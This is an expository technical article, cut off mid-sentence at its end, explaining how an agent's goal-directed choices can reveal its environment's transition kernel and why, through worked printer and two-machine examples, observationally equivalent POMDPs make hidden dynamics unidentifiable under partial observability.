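# Why behaviour cannot identify hidden environment dynamics under partial observability

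## How an agent's behaviour can reveal its environment

Behavioural identification means recovering an environment's rules from the choices of an agent acting in it. If a skipper always takes the long channel at low tide, an onlooker who knows where the boat is going and trusts the skipper's judgement can infer something about the depth of the short one. Machine learning researchers ask how much of an environment's workings an outsider can reconstruct from only the goals an artificial agent receives and the actions it picks.

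An agent's behaviour can reveal nearly everything about how its environment works if the agent sees the environment's whole state and is good enough at enough goals. In most environments, however, part of the state is hidden. A card player does not see the other hands, and a doctor has to infer the disease from its symptoms. Two quite different sets of hidden rules can then produce the same observations whatever the agent does, in which case even a perfect agent's behaviour cannot show which set is real.

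In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved the central result, that the choices of any agent that reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals contain enough information to simulate its environment. They were answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that an intelligent agent can do without an internal model because the world is its own best model. They compare their method with two older problems. Planning works out what to do from a model of the environment and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from the model and the behaviour. Their method works out the model from the goal and the behaviour.

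### States, actions and the transition kernel

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process, which is the standard Markov decision process of reinforcement learning without the rewards. It has finitely many states and actions. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The transition kernel is the table of these probabilities, with one entry for every combination of current state, action and next state. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has a kernel of 2,000 entries, of which 1,900 are free to vary because the probabilities for each state and action must add up to one.

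Richens and colleagues further assume that the process is stationary, meaning that the kernel stays the same over time, and communicating, meaning that some finite sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. They also assume that there are at least two actions, and that the agent sees the current state and follows a deterministic policy, so that the same history and goal always produce the same action. These assumptions are common in the theory of reinforcement learning, but the proof depends heavily on them. Because the process is communicating, the agent can return to a given state and repeat the same action as often as a goal requires, and because it is stationary, those tries are independent repetitions of one experiment.

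### Goals, depth and regret

The goals are expressed in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A basic goal specifies a set of acceptable states and actions and a time: "now", "next" (at the following step) or "eventually" (at any later step). Basic goals can be arranged in a fixed order, and several such sequences can be joined as alternatives by "or". In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either carry out a repair, with every action giving the right result at once, or go and alert an engineer. A competent robot compares the odds of completing the repair with those of finding the engineer, so an onlooker can learn something about those odds by seeing which way it sets off.

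Goal depth is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in sequence. It does not limit the number of time steps, so "eventually reach the engineer" has depth one even if the walk takes a thousand steps. The agent gets only one try at each sequence. If the goal is to reach s eventually, take action a there and be in s′ at the next step, then an agent that reaches s, takes a and lands somewhere else has failed that sequence.

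Regret, or failure rate, measures how far the agent falls short of the best that anyone could do. Richens and colleagues write it as δ and require that, for every goal up to some maximum depth,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best achievable probability).

If the best possible policy would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a regret of 0.25 must reach it at least 60% of the time. The definition concerns only performance, not how the agent was trained, what its architecture is, or whether its preferences satisfy the axioms of rational choice.

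With p for the true value of one entry in the kernel, p̂ for the observer's estimate of it and d for the maximum depth, the theorem gives the bound

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The error shrinks as the agent's regret falls or as the goals get deeper. For any regret bound below 1, deep enough goals make the estimate as accurate as desired, provided the agent still meets that bound at that depth.

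### Reading a probability off a single choice

Suppose an observer wants to know p, the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The observer picks some other action b and a number of attempts n. An attempt means going to s, taking a and seeing where the environment lands, and a landing in s′ counts as a success. The agent then receives a goal with two alternatives:

- take a as the very first action, and afterwards get at most k successes in n attempts; or
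- take b as the very first action, and afterwards get more than k successes in n attempts.

The agent's first action shows which alternative it has chosen, because starting with a rules out the second and starting with b rules out the first. The observer therefore doesn't have to wait for the attempts themselves.

After the opening, the agent cannot influence the count, because it must take action a whenever it is in s, and chance decides where it lands. It can only find its way back to s, and in a communicating environment some policy does this with probability one. To prove that no policy can do better, Richens and colleagues add an imaginary action that takes the agent straight back to s from any state. An extra action can never lower the best achievable probability. With it, the number of successes X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p. They then show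 that a policy without the extra action does equally well, so the best achievable probability is P(X ≤ k) for the first alternative and P(X > k) for the second.

An agent with zero regret chooses the more likely alternative. When k is small, "more than k" is more likely, so the agent starts with b. The observer repeats the question with larger and larger k until the agent switches to a. The agent switches at the median of the binomial distribution, which is within one success of the mean np, so dividing the value of k at the switch by n gives an estimate of p.

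Take p = 0.3 and n = 20. The mean is 6 successes, and around it the choice looks like this:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.76 | b |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | b |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.39 | a |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.23 | a |

The switch comes at k = 6. The algorithm that Richens and colleagues publish subtracts half a success before dividing, which gives (6 − 0.5)/20 = 0.275, an error of 0.025. Their general bound applies to the plain ratio, 6/20 = 0.30, which is exactly right here. The opening action is one sub-goal and each attempt adds two more, so 20 attempts make a goal of depth 41. At zero regret, the bound is then √(0.42/40), or about 0.10. Using 20 as the depth gives 0.15, which is looser than necessary. The bound of 0.10 is one standard deviation, about 2 successes in 20, and a median never lies further than that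 from the mean.

Regret makes the switching point less precise but does not remove it. An agent with δ = 0.5 may open with a whenever the first alternative is at least half as likely as the second, and with b whenever the second is at least half as likely as the first. In the example, such an agent must still open with b at k = 4 and with a at k = 7, but it can open with either at 5 and 6. The observer therefore finds the switch at 5, 6 or 7 and puts p between 0.25 and 0.35. In the general proof, the same reasoning limits the switching point to values where both tails of the distribution hold at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) of the probability, and the one-sided Chebyshev inequality then gives the error bound. Richens and colleagues show that when the regret is small and the number of attempts is large, the error falls faster, as a term in δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

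The general bound guarantees high accuracy only for deep goals. At zero regret, guaranteeing an estimate of p = 0.3 to within 0.01 takes 2,100 attempts, which means a goal of depth 4,201. Rare transitions can disappear from the recovered model entirely. If p is 0.001 and n is 20, the agent opens with a at every k, so the estimate is zero, even though the absolute error is only 0.001. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited depth or some regret need not have learned the improbable transitions at all.

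*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) improves the estimate by asking the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. This locates the peak of the distribution, whereas the original method locates its middle. With n attempts and no regret, the error is then at most 1/(2(n + 1)). In the running example, the agent switches at r = 6, which gives an estimate of 6.5/21 ≈ 0.31 and an error bound of 0.024, about four times tighter than before. However, the procedure first checks whether the agent is competent on the transition in question, and that check uses the true probability or a good independent estimate of it. The method therefore suits an auditor with a simulator better than someone who wants to discover unknown dynamics.

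*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumption that the agent is deterministic. An agent that randomises its first action must still choose the better of two alternatives with probability above one half when the gap between them is wide enough, so the observer looks at which action is more frequent. This method requires a regret below one half and is somewhat less accurate, but the error still falls in proportion to 1/√n.

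### How much competence the argument needs

The theorem assumes bounded regret on every goal up to the maximum depth, a set too large for any real agent to master. But for one transition, the proof uses only the n either-or goals obtained by varying k. An observer who wants the whole kernel repeats this procedure for each entry.

Even so, the requirement may be hard to meet for very deep goals. Lu and colleagues prove that if goals can be of any depth, then for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal deterministic agent guided only by the current state and the goal will do worse than that rate permits on some goal. This does not contradict Richens and colleagues, whose bound is for a fixed depth and whose agents may use memory. But it somewhat weakens the promise of arbitrary accuracy, which depends on making the goals deeper without increasing the regret. An imperfect agent's regret will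 probably increase as the goals get deeper.

The breadth of the goals matters as much as their depth. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an observer learns from an agent that is optimal for just one reward function. If the observer starts with a uniform distribution over all possible kernels, the optimal policy conveys exactly one choice of action per state, or the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions that is about 46 bits, while the kernel has 1,900 unknown real numbers. An observer who knows only how the agent pursues one reward therefore knows very little about the kernel. The rest of the information in the theorem comes from giving the same agent many different goals.

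Harwood and colleagues also object, reasonably, that the goals in the theorem seem unnatural, since nobody trains a robot to cross a doorway at most six times out of twenty. Richens and colleagues reply in effect that other sets of goals would probably work as well, and they give a second algorithm with simpler ones. The proof that the policy contains the information holds even if nobody ever wants such goals, but the method works in practice only if the agent handles them sensibly.

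### Agents that look only one step ahead

At depth one, the error bound places no useful limit on the error, and Richens and colleagues show that no better argument could provide one. They consider agents whose goal is always to be in some set of states at the next step. An optimal agent picks the action most likely to land in that set, so its entire behaviour amounts to a list of the best action for each starting state and target set.

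If all actions in an environment have the same effect, every action is optimal for every immediate goal, so any choices the observer has recorded are optimal there too. This holds whatever value between 0 and 1 the shared transition probability P(s′ | s) takes. Since such an environment fits the observed choices as well as the real one does, the choices put no limit on any single entry of the transition kernel.

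The observer learns that one action is at least as likely as another to reach a given target, but comparisons between actions alone don't give a numerical probability. Counting goals avoid this limitation because the observer chooses the threshold k and can vary it to compare the unknown probability with a known fraction.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the simpler of their two algorithms on agents that do not meet the theorem's conditions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of experience, and then asked each agent questions of increasing depth, from 10 to 600.

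All the agents violated the theorem's main assumption. At every level of training and every depth, the agent failed completely on some goals, with a regret of 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered kernels were still fairly accurate. Their average error fell roughly as one over the square root of the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed at about 0.04. Low average regret can therefore be enough to recover a fairly accurate kernel in practice, at least in the one small random environment tested.

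For a single trained agent, deeper questions stop helping quite soon. With 10,000 steps of experience, the average error drops from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200 and stays there up to depth 600. With 500 steps, it falls only from 0.171 to 0.155. The likely reason is that each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its own experience and planned with those estimates. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average. A probability of around 0.2 estimated from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the error that remains at depth 200 and beyond. Past a certain depth, the algorithm therefore seems to recover the agent's estimates accurately, including their errors.

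Richens and colleagues make the same point in general terms. If an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the algorithm returns that model, even if the model is wrong. The recovered numbers describe the real environment only on the premise that the agent actually succeeds there. Every agent in the experiment also had an explicit model from the start, so the experiment shows only that an outsider can extract such a model from choices alone. The claim that an agent trained without a model must still acquire one rests on the theorem, and holds only for agents that meet the regret bound.

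### When part of the state is hidden

So far we have assumed that the agent sees which state it is in. The usual model without that assumption is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It keeps the states, the actions and the transition kernel, and adds a set of observations and an observation kernel, which gives the probability O(o | s) of each observation o when the environment is in state s. (In some versions this probability also depends on the last action.) The agent receives o and never sees s. Full observation is the special case in which no two states can produce the same observation.

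An agent in a POMDP can still reason about where it is. The belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the history of observations and actions. Starting from a belief b, an agent that takes action a and then receives observation o moves to a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sum runs over all the states s that the environment might have been in, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. The sum predicts where the environment has gone, and the factor in front corrects the prediction in the light of what the agent has just observed.

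Consider a battery that is either charged or flat, with an unreliable indicator light. A charged battery stays charged after one use with probability 0.9, and a flat one stays flat. The light is green with probability 0.8 when the battery is charged and 0.3 when it is flat. Someone who starts with even odds and uses the battery once should believe it is charged with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the light then shows green, that probability should rise to (0.45 × 0.8) / (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.3), or about 0.69.

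That calculation uses both kernels. A person who assumed different probabilities for how batteries run down, or for how the light behaves, would have reached a different belief from the same history. The observations depend on both kernels together, and neither the agent nor anyone watching it can see the hidden state, so they can't check each kernel separately.

The theorem is proved only for fully observed environments. Its goals refer to specific states, s and s′, and counting successes becomes difficult when the agent cannot tell whether it has reached them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they do not know what an agent in a partially observed environment "would have to learn about latent variables" (the hidden part of the state) to be equally flexible. Cifuentes has since proposed an extension to partially observable environments.

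## Why the method fails when hidden states look alike

Suppose an office printer's display reads "ready" between pages, whether its ink cartridge is good or bad. Each page comes out either clean or smudged, with odds that depend on the cartridge. An observer using the counting method has to define an attempt by what is visible, so an attempt is the agent printing when the display reads "ready", and a clean page counts as a success. But "ready" covers two hidden states with different chances of success, so there is no single probability p for the method to find.

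### An average in place of a probability

Write h for the history so far and b for the belief state that it leads to. The chance that action a produces the observation o′ next is then

P(o′ | h, a) = Σ b(s) Σ P(s′ | s, a) O(o′ | s′),

where the first sum runs over the states s that the environment may be in and the second over the states s′ that it may move to. The second sum is the chance of o′ from one particular hidden state. The formula as a whole is the average of those chances, weighted by the belief state. For the printer it reduces to

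P(clean) = b × (chance with a good cartridge) + (1 − b) × (chance with a bad one),

with b now standing for the belief that the cartridge is good.

Suppose the result is 0.5. A belief of 0.5 about the cartridge would produce it with chances of 0.8 and 0.2, or with chances of 0.9 and 0.1. A belief of 0.25 with chances of 0.8 and 0.4 would also produce it. The belief and the two chances are three unknowns, and the result gives only one equation. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives this as the reason the original proof doesn't carry over. The success probabilities of the two alternatives become mixtures over the hidden states that fit the observation, so low regret no longer guarantees that an observer can recover the kernel.

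However, a counting goal involves a long series of pages, which contains more information than a single page. The proof's treatment of the series shows why the method still fails.

### The step that breaks

Richens and colleagues first show that once the agent is back in state s, its chance of completing the rest of the goal depends only on s. The probabilities of the attempts therefore multiply, with a factor of p for each success and 1 − p for each failure. Any particular order of r successes in n attempts has probability p^r (1 − p)^(n − r), so the number of successes is binomial.

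At the printer, the agent returns to an observation rather than a state. The history still affects the probability that the next page is clean, because the earlier pages are evidence about the cartridge. Suppose that half of all cartridges are good and print cleanly 80% of the time, while bad ones print cleanly 20% of the time. The first page is clean with probability 0.5. If it is clean, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the cartridge is good to 0.8, and the probability of a second clean page becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a smudge, it would be 0.32. The probability of two clean pages in a row is therefore 0.34, compared with 0.25 if the pages were independent.

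For a particular order of r clean pages in n, the correct probability is

½ × 0.8^r × 0.2^(n − r) + ½ × 0.2^r × 0.8^(n − r),

and the number of clean pages follows a mixture of two binomial distributions. *The Sparse Hausdorff Moment Problem, with Application to Topic Models* (2020) calls this set-up a k-coin model: chance picks one of k coins, and the flips are independent only for someone who knows which coin it is.

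All of this applies to observation goals, whose success depends only on observations and actions. Success at a hidden-state goal depends on the hidden state, whether or not the agent can see it. If an umpire who could see the cartridge counted only pages from good cartridges, every counted page would have the same chance of 0.8, and the binomial distribution would apply again. Cifuentes's extension relies on hidden-state goals. Cifuentes accepts that an optimal agent for observation goals need not know the underlying world, for example when every state looks the same, and leaves open which transitions an observer could recover from such an agent.

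### Two printers, one answer

We can compare the 20/80 printer just described with a 10/90 printer, in which a bad cartridge prints cleanly 10% of the time and a good one 90%. Each printer is equally likely to start with a good or a bad cartridge, and the cartridge is never replaced.

The observer asks the agent whether at most k or more than k of the next 20 pages will be clean. In the original method, the agent answers with its first action, but here that action might change the hidden state or provide evidence about it. Nayebi avoids this problem by letting the agent answer through a separate report bit that has no effect on the environment, and this example does the same. The table also includes an ordinary printer that has only one kind of cartridge and prints cleanly half the time.

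| k | At most k clean, 20/80 printer | At most k clean, 10/90 printer | At most k clean, ordinary printer | Optimal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | below 0.01 | more than k |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.02 | more than k |
| 9 | 0.499 | 0.499997 | 0.41 | more than k |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.500003 | 0.59 | at most k |
| 14 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.98 | at most k |
| 17 | 0.90 | 0.66 | above 0.99 | at most k |

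The distributions are very different, but all three have a median of 10. At every threshold, an optimal agent therefore gives the same answer for all three printers, and the method returns (10 − 0.5)/20 = 0.475 for each. That is a good estimate for the ordinary printer, but no cartridge in the other two has a chance close to that. If the theorem applied, the error at this depth would be at most 0.09 for a true value of 0.2, but the actual error is more than three times as large.

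Deeper goals don't help. For every even number of pages, the median is exactly half that number in both two-cartridge printers, so the estimate creeps towards 0.5 as the goals get longer. (With an odd number there is one threshold at which the two answers are equally good, and it is the same threshold in both.)

A little regret makes the problem worse, because the middle of each mixture has almost no probability and the two answers are nearly equally good over a wide range of k. An agent with a regret of 0.1 must still switch at exactly 10 on the ordinary printer, but it may switch anywhere from 7 to 13 on the 20/80 printer and anywhere from 4 to 16 on the 10/90 printer. For the 10/90 printer, that would put the estimate between 0.175 and 0.775.

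The method recovers the average chance of success here only because good and bad cartridges are equally likely. If 60% of the cartridges in the 20/80 printer are bad, the average chance of a clean page is 0.44, but the median number of clean pages in 20 is 6 and the method returns 0.275. With longer series, the estimate approaches 0.2, the chance for the more common cartridge. The good cartridges then barely affect the estimate, and the switch at 20 pages stays at 6 even if they print cleanly 90% of the time.

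### Does the permanent cartridge cause the failure?

These printers break another of the theorem's assumptions, that the environment is communicating, because nothing the agent does can turn a bad cartridge into a good one. But meeting that assumption doesn't remove the problem.

Suppose the cartridge's quality flips with probability 0.01 after each page, so that every state is now reachable. No flip occurs between the first and last pages in 83% of 20-page runs, so the distributions change little. The median doesn't change, because swapping good with bad and clean with smudged leaves each printer the same. Eight clean pages are as likely as twelve, and the method still returns 0.475 for both printers. Over thousands of pages, the cartridge flips so often that the fraction of clean pages settles near one half, and the method then gives a very precise estimate of the long-run average.

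Hidden states that respond to the agent cause a different difficulty. In the fully observed case, the agent cannot influence the count. By contrast, a printer might have a print head that is always dry after a page and refills, unseen, with probability one half at each step the agent waits. A full head prints cleanly with probability 0.8 and a dry one with probability 0.2. If the agent prints at once, its chance of a clean page is 0.2. This rises to 0.5 after one step of waiting, 0.65 after two and 0.725 after three. The agent's choice of when to print therefore determines the mixture of full and dry heads it prints with.

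An agent that wants few clean pages will hurry, and one that wants many will wait. At k = 10, the agent can keep the number of clean pages to 10 or fewer with probability 0.9994, or exceed 10 with probability up to 0.997. These probabilities no longer add up to one, and the switch doesn't mark the median of any single distribution. The agent still switches at 10, so the method again returns 0.475. This printer satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions about the environment, and the only thing missing is the agent's ability to see the print head.

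### Better questions

The 20/80 and 10/90 printers are nevertheless easy to tell apart by asking the agent whether the number of clean pages will be extreme (at most 2 or at least 18) or in between. An extreme count has a probability of about 0.21 on the 20/80 printer and 0.68 on the 10/90 printer, so an optimal agent gives opposite answers. The question is no deeper than the earlier ones and uses the same goal language, since it only groups the possible orders of clean and smudged pages differently. It still works with the slow flipping, when the probability is below 0.35 on the 20/80 printer and above 0.55 on the 10/90 printer.

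Four pages are enough to tell these two printers apart, because the chance that all four come out alike is 0.41 on one and 0.66 on the other. If the agent can choose when to print, the goal must also specify how long it waits. If the goal requires ten idle steps before each page, the head is almost certainly full every time, and the agent can no longer choose to print sooner or later.

Another remedy is to ask the question later. A policy assigns a choice to every history, so an observer with full access to it can ask the original question as if the printer had just produced 20 clean pages. The agent would then be practically certain that the cartridge is good. It switches at 16 on the 20/80 printer and at 18 on the 10/90 printer, so the method returns 0.775 and 0.875, both reasonable estimates for the good cartridge.

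For an observer who does not know in advance which printers to compare, the distribution of the count determines the success chances of m hidden types if and only if each series has at least 2m − 1 attempts. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites this result from the statistician Blischke, who gave it in 1964. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the same condition for repeated yes-or-no judgements by a language model, where two hidden types require three judgements per item. It adds that the solution is unique only up to relabelling, meaning that the data cannot show which name belongs to which type.

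Two pages are too few, a problem that *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) illustrates with a two-trial mixture. A printer could have a supply in which 64% of the cartridges print cleanly with probability 0.275 and 36% with probability 0.9. Its chance of one clean page is 0.5 and of two in a row 0.34, exactly as on the 20/80 printer. The printers first differ in their chance of three clean pages in a row, which is 0.276 with this supply and 0.260 on the 20/80 printer.

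Blischke's condition assumes that the observer knows the exact distribution of the count, but an agent's choice reveals only which of two events is more likely. In the supply with 60% bad cartridges, suppose the observer wants to know whether the good ones print a clean page with probability 0.8 or 0.9. Asking the agent to bet on whether at least 18 pages will be clean doesn't help, because the probability is 0.08 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, so an optimal agent bets against it in both. The observer has to compare "at least 18" with an event less likely than "fewer than 18", such as exactly 4 clean pages, which has a probability of 0.13 in both cases. The agent then prefers exactly 4 if the good cartridges' probability is 0.8, and at least 18 if it is 0.9. What the observer can learn therefore depends heavily on which events the agent is asked to compare, and Nayebi shows that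 even-odds bets on every possible test can still leave some probabilities undetermined.

### When no observation goal helps

In each of these cases, the two environments give some sequence of observations a different probability, so choosing a goal that depends on this difference can fix the failure, at least in principle. If no sequence of actions produces such a difference, the environments are observationally equivalent, and no goal defined over observations can fix the failure.

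A small change to the printers is enough to make the method fail. Suppose the cartridge is chosen at random before every page, again with even odds. Earlier pages then give no evidence about the next one. On both printers, each page is clean with probability 0.5, independently of the others, so any particular sequence of 20 clean and smudged pages has probability 1/2²⁰. The question about extreme counts, which distinguished the printers before, now has the same answer for both, as does every other question about the pages. The printers still differ, because a good cartridge prints cleanly 80% of the time on one and 90% on the other.

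The problem also arises in environments where the agent's actions make a difference. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) constructs two POMDPs whose dynamics differ between states that look alike, yet any sequence of actions gives the same distribution over all future observations in both. Every policy therefore achieves every observation goal with the same probability in both environments. A policy that is optimal in one is also optimal in the other, so deeper goals or lower regret cannot help the observer tell them apart.

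## Different hidden dynamics with identical observable behaviour

Two POMDPs are observationally equivalent if they share the same actions and observations and give every observation sequence the same probability under every action sequence. The 20/80 and 10/90 printers are equivalent when a new cartridge is picked at random before every page. The hidden state in that example never lasts longer than one page, but two environments can also be equivalent when their hidden states persist for many steps and affect how long the agent has to wait.

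### One matrix for each action and observation

To check equivalence, it helps to combine the two kernels. For each action a and observation o, let M(a, o) be the table whose entry for states s and s′ is

P(s′ | s, a) × O(o | s′),

the chance that action a takes the environment from s to s′ and that the agent then sees o. Paz (1971), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Automata*, defined a whole class of machines by such matrices, with one for each pair of input and output. One of his examples is an animal that responds to a series of stimuli while its internal state changes.

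Let b be the row of starting probabilities for the hidden states, and let 1 be a column of ones. The probability of an observation sequence under a fixed action sequence is then

P(o₁ … oₜ | a₁ … aₜ) = b M(a₁, o₁) M(a₂, o₂) … M(aₜ, oₜ) 1.

Each multiplication sums over the hidden states the environment may have passed through, and the final column sums over the states it may have ended in. Two POMDPs can therefore have quite different matrices and still give the same value for every product of this form. For the 20/80 printer with a new cartridge for every page, both rows of the clean-page matrix are (0.4, 0.1), and for the 10/90 printer they are (0.45, 0.05). Both pairs add up to 0.5, so the products are equal.

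### Why no observation goal can separate equivalent environments

The definition refers only to fixed action sequences, whereas a real agent reacts to what it sees. This turns out to make no difference. Write h for a complete history a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ, and let the policy π choose each action with a probability that depends on the history up to that point. The probability of h is then the product of two factors:

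P(h | π) = (π's probability of a₁, times its probability of a₂ given a₁ and o₁, and so on) × (b M(a₁, o₁) … M(aₜ, oₜ) 1).

The product takes this form because the agent cannot see the hidden state. Its action probabilities are the same whichever hidden path the environment took, so the first factor comes out of the sum over paths. That factor depends only on the policy, and the second factor is the same in two equivalent POMDPs by definition, so every policy produces every history with the same probability in both. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separation to compare candidate models by how well they fit recorded data. It leaves out the factor for the policy that collected the data because that factor is the same for every model.

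Goals that use "eventually" have no deadline, so a finite history, however long, may not settle whether they are met. But the probabilities of all finite histories determine the probability of meeting any such goal. The chance of eventually seeing a green light, for example, is the limit of the chance of seeing one within t steps as t grows.

Each policy therefore has the same chance of achieving any given observation goal in both environments, so the best achievable chance and the policy's regret are also the same. This means that the same policies have a regret of at most δ on a set of observation goals in both environments, for every δ and at any goal depth.

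This puts a floor under the observer's error. Suppose that some entry of the transition kernel is p in one environment and q in the other, and that the observer's method turns a policy into an estimate p̂. The same policy could have come from either environment, so the method has to return the same p̂ for both. Because

|p̂ − p| + |p̂ − q| ≥ |p − q|,

the estimate misses by at least half the difference in one of the two. Letting the observer also watch the agent at work for a million steps doesn't lower the floor, since the histories have the same distribution too. A method that uses random numbers is no better on average.

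The agent may know the true kernel, perhaps because its designers built it in, and its behaviour may depend on that knowledge. For example, when two buttons are equally good, it might always press the left one in one environment and the right one in the other. An observer who knows only that the agent is competent still has no reason to treat this choice as evidence about the kernel, because an agent could press either button in either environment without performing worse.

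The argument doesn't extend to hidden-state goals, because the definition of equivalence doesn't require the hidden states to match.

### The two machines

Consider a machine that processes jobs and has two buttons, "wait" and "reset". Its display shows either "idle" or "busy", and "busy" hides two states, B1 and B2. Resetting always returns the machine to idle. Waiting always takes it from idle to busy, and otherwise works as follows in two versions of the machine:

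| State before "wait" | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | B1 with chance 0.5, B2 with chance 0.5 | B1 for certain |
| B1 | stays 0.5, ends 0.5 | stays 0.5, becomes B2 0.15, ends 0.35 |
| B2 | stays 0.8, ends 0.2 | stays 0.8, ends 0.2 |

Both machines start idle. "Ends" means that the job finishes and the display returns to idle. In Machine 1, each job is either quick or slow from the start. In Machine 2, all jobs start the same way and some slow down partway through. An engineer who wanted to speed up the machine would look for the fault in a different place in each case.

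The display gives no clue to which machine it belongs to. Suppose that it has just turned busy. In Machine 1, the chance that it is still busy after n further waits is

½ × 0.5ⁿ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ,

which gives 0.65, 0.445 and 0.3185 for n = 1, 2 and 3. In Machine 2, the job is certainly in B1 at first. After one further wait, it is in B1 with chance 0.5 and in B2 with chance 0.15, a total of 0.65. After two, the chances are 0.25 and 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.195, which add up to 0.445. After three, they are 0.125 and 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.195 × 0.8 = 0.1935, or 0.3185 together.

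To prove that the agreement continues for ever, take any history that ends with the display showing "busy". Let b₁ be the probability that Machine 1 produces this history and ends up in B1, and let b₂ be the same for B2. The claim is that the corresponding probabilities in Machine 2 are

(2b₁, b₂ − b₁).

When a job begins from idle, Machine 1 is equally likely to be in B1 or B2. If the two probabilities sum to 1, the rule turns (0.5, 0.5) into (1, 0), which is correct for Machine 2. We then need to check that the rule still holds after every possible next event.

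If the agent waits and the display stays busy, Machine 1 moves from (b₁, b₂) to (0.5b₁, 0.8b₂), which the rule turns into (b₁, 0.8b₂ − 0.5b₁). Machine 2 starts from (2b₁, b₂ − b₁). Its new probability for B1 is 0.5 × 2b₁ = b₁, and its new probability for B2 is

0.15 × 2b₁ + 0.8 × (b₂ − b₁) = 0.8b₂ − 0.5b₁,

as the rule requires.

If the agent waits and the display turns idle, the probability is 0.5b₁ + 0.2b₂ in Machine 1 and 0.35 × 2b₁ + 0.2 × (b₂ − b₁) in Machine 2, which are equal. If the agent presses "reset", all the probability moves to idle, giving b₁ + b₂ in Machine 1 and 2b₁ + (b₂ − b₁) in Machine 2, which are also equal.

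The rule therefore holds after every history. Because it also preserves the total, each history has the same probability under both machines, so they are observationally equivalent. The second number, b₂ − b₁, is never negative, because in Machine 1 each job is equally likely to begin in B1 or B2, and B2 lasts longer.

An observer cannot use any set of observation goals to determine which machine an agent is operating, because of the argument about regret. The chance that a new job begins in B1 is 0.5 in Machine 1 and 1 in Machine 2, so any single estimate of it is wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them. Swapping the names B1 and B2 in Machine 2 doesn't reduce this error, because the chance for Machine 2 becomes 0, which is still 0.5 away from the chance for Machine 1.

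### The same decisions for different reasons

An agent must still make decisions to operate these machines well. Suppose it has ten steps left to see a job finish by itself, with the display going from "busy" to "idle" on a wait. It can either wait for all ten steps or reset immediately, which uses one step for the reset and another to start a new job.

| Further steps the job has already stayed busy | Success if the agent waits | Success if it resets now, then waits |
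|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.934 | 0.914 |
| 5 | 0.902 | 0.914 |

An agent choosing between these two plans should wait for a young job and give up on an older one. In Machine 1 this is because an older job has probably been slow from the start, and in Machine 2 because it has probably slowed down since it started. The numbers are the same in both machines because they depend only on how long the display stays busy. After five further steps, an agent that still waits does 1.3% worse than the better plan in both machines.

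The counting method works even on these machines if the observer counts something visible. Suppose an attempt consists of starting a new job from idle and then waiting once more, and succeeds if the display is still busy. Every attempt starts from the same hidden state, so the attempts are independent, and each succeeds with probability 0.65. With 20 attempts, an optimal agent switches at k = 13, and the published formula gives (13 − 0.5)/20 = 0.625, a fair estimate of how often jobs last beyond their first step. But the 0.65 is an average over two types of job in Machine 1, and the sum of the probabilities of two outcomes for a single type in Machine 2. Testing whether jobs last longer gives probabilities of 0.445, 0.3185 and so on, which are also the same for both machines.

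### The starting state matters

The two machines match because they both start idle. If someone could put Machine 1 directly into B1, the display would still be busy after one wait with probability 0.5. In Machine 2, that probability is at least 0.65 from any busy starting state, so the machines would no longer be equivalent. The mismatch also shows up in the rule, which turns Machine 1's (1, 0) into (2, −1), where one probability is negative.

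Paz distinguishes between equivalence from a fixed start, used here, and stricter kinds that compare all possible starts. He says that one machine covers another if every starting distribution of the second has a counterpart in the first with the same observable behaviour. Machine 1 covers Machine 2 because B2 behaves the same in both machines, and Machine 2's B1 behaves like an even chance of B1 or B2 in Machine 1. Machine 2 does not cover Machine 1.

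Another of Paz's theorems implies that the only three-state machines that match Machine 1 from every possible start are relabelled copies of it. But the agent and observer cannot set the hidden state directly. Their two buttons lead into "busy" only through "idle", so they always encounter Machine 1's two types of job mixed in fixed proportions.

### A continuum of machines

Machines 1 and 2 are the ends of a whole range of equivalent machines. Let a new job begin in B1 with chance t and in B2 with chance 1 − t, and let B1 become B2 with some chance u at each wait. B1 still stays as it is with chance 0.5, so it ends with chance 0.5 − u, and B2 is unchanged. For the display to be still busy after one further step with probability 0.65, we need

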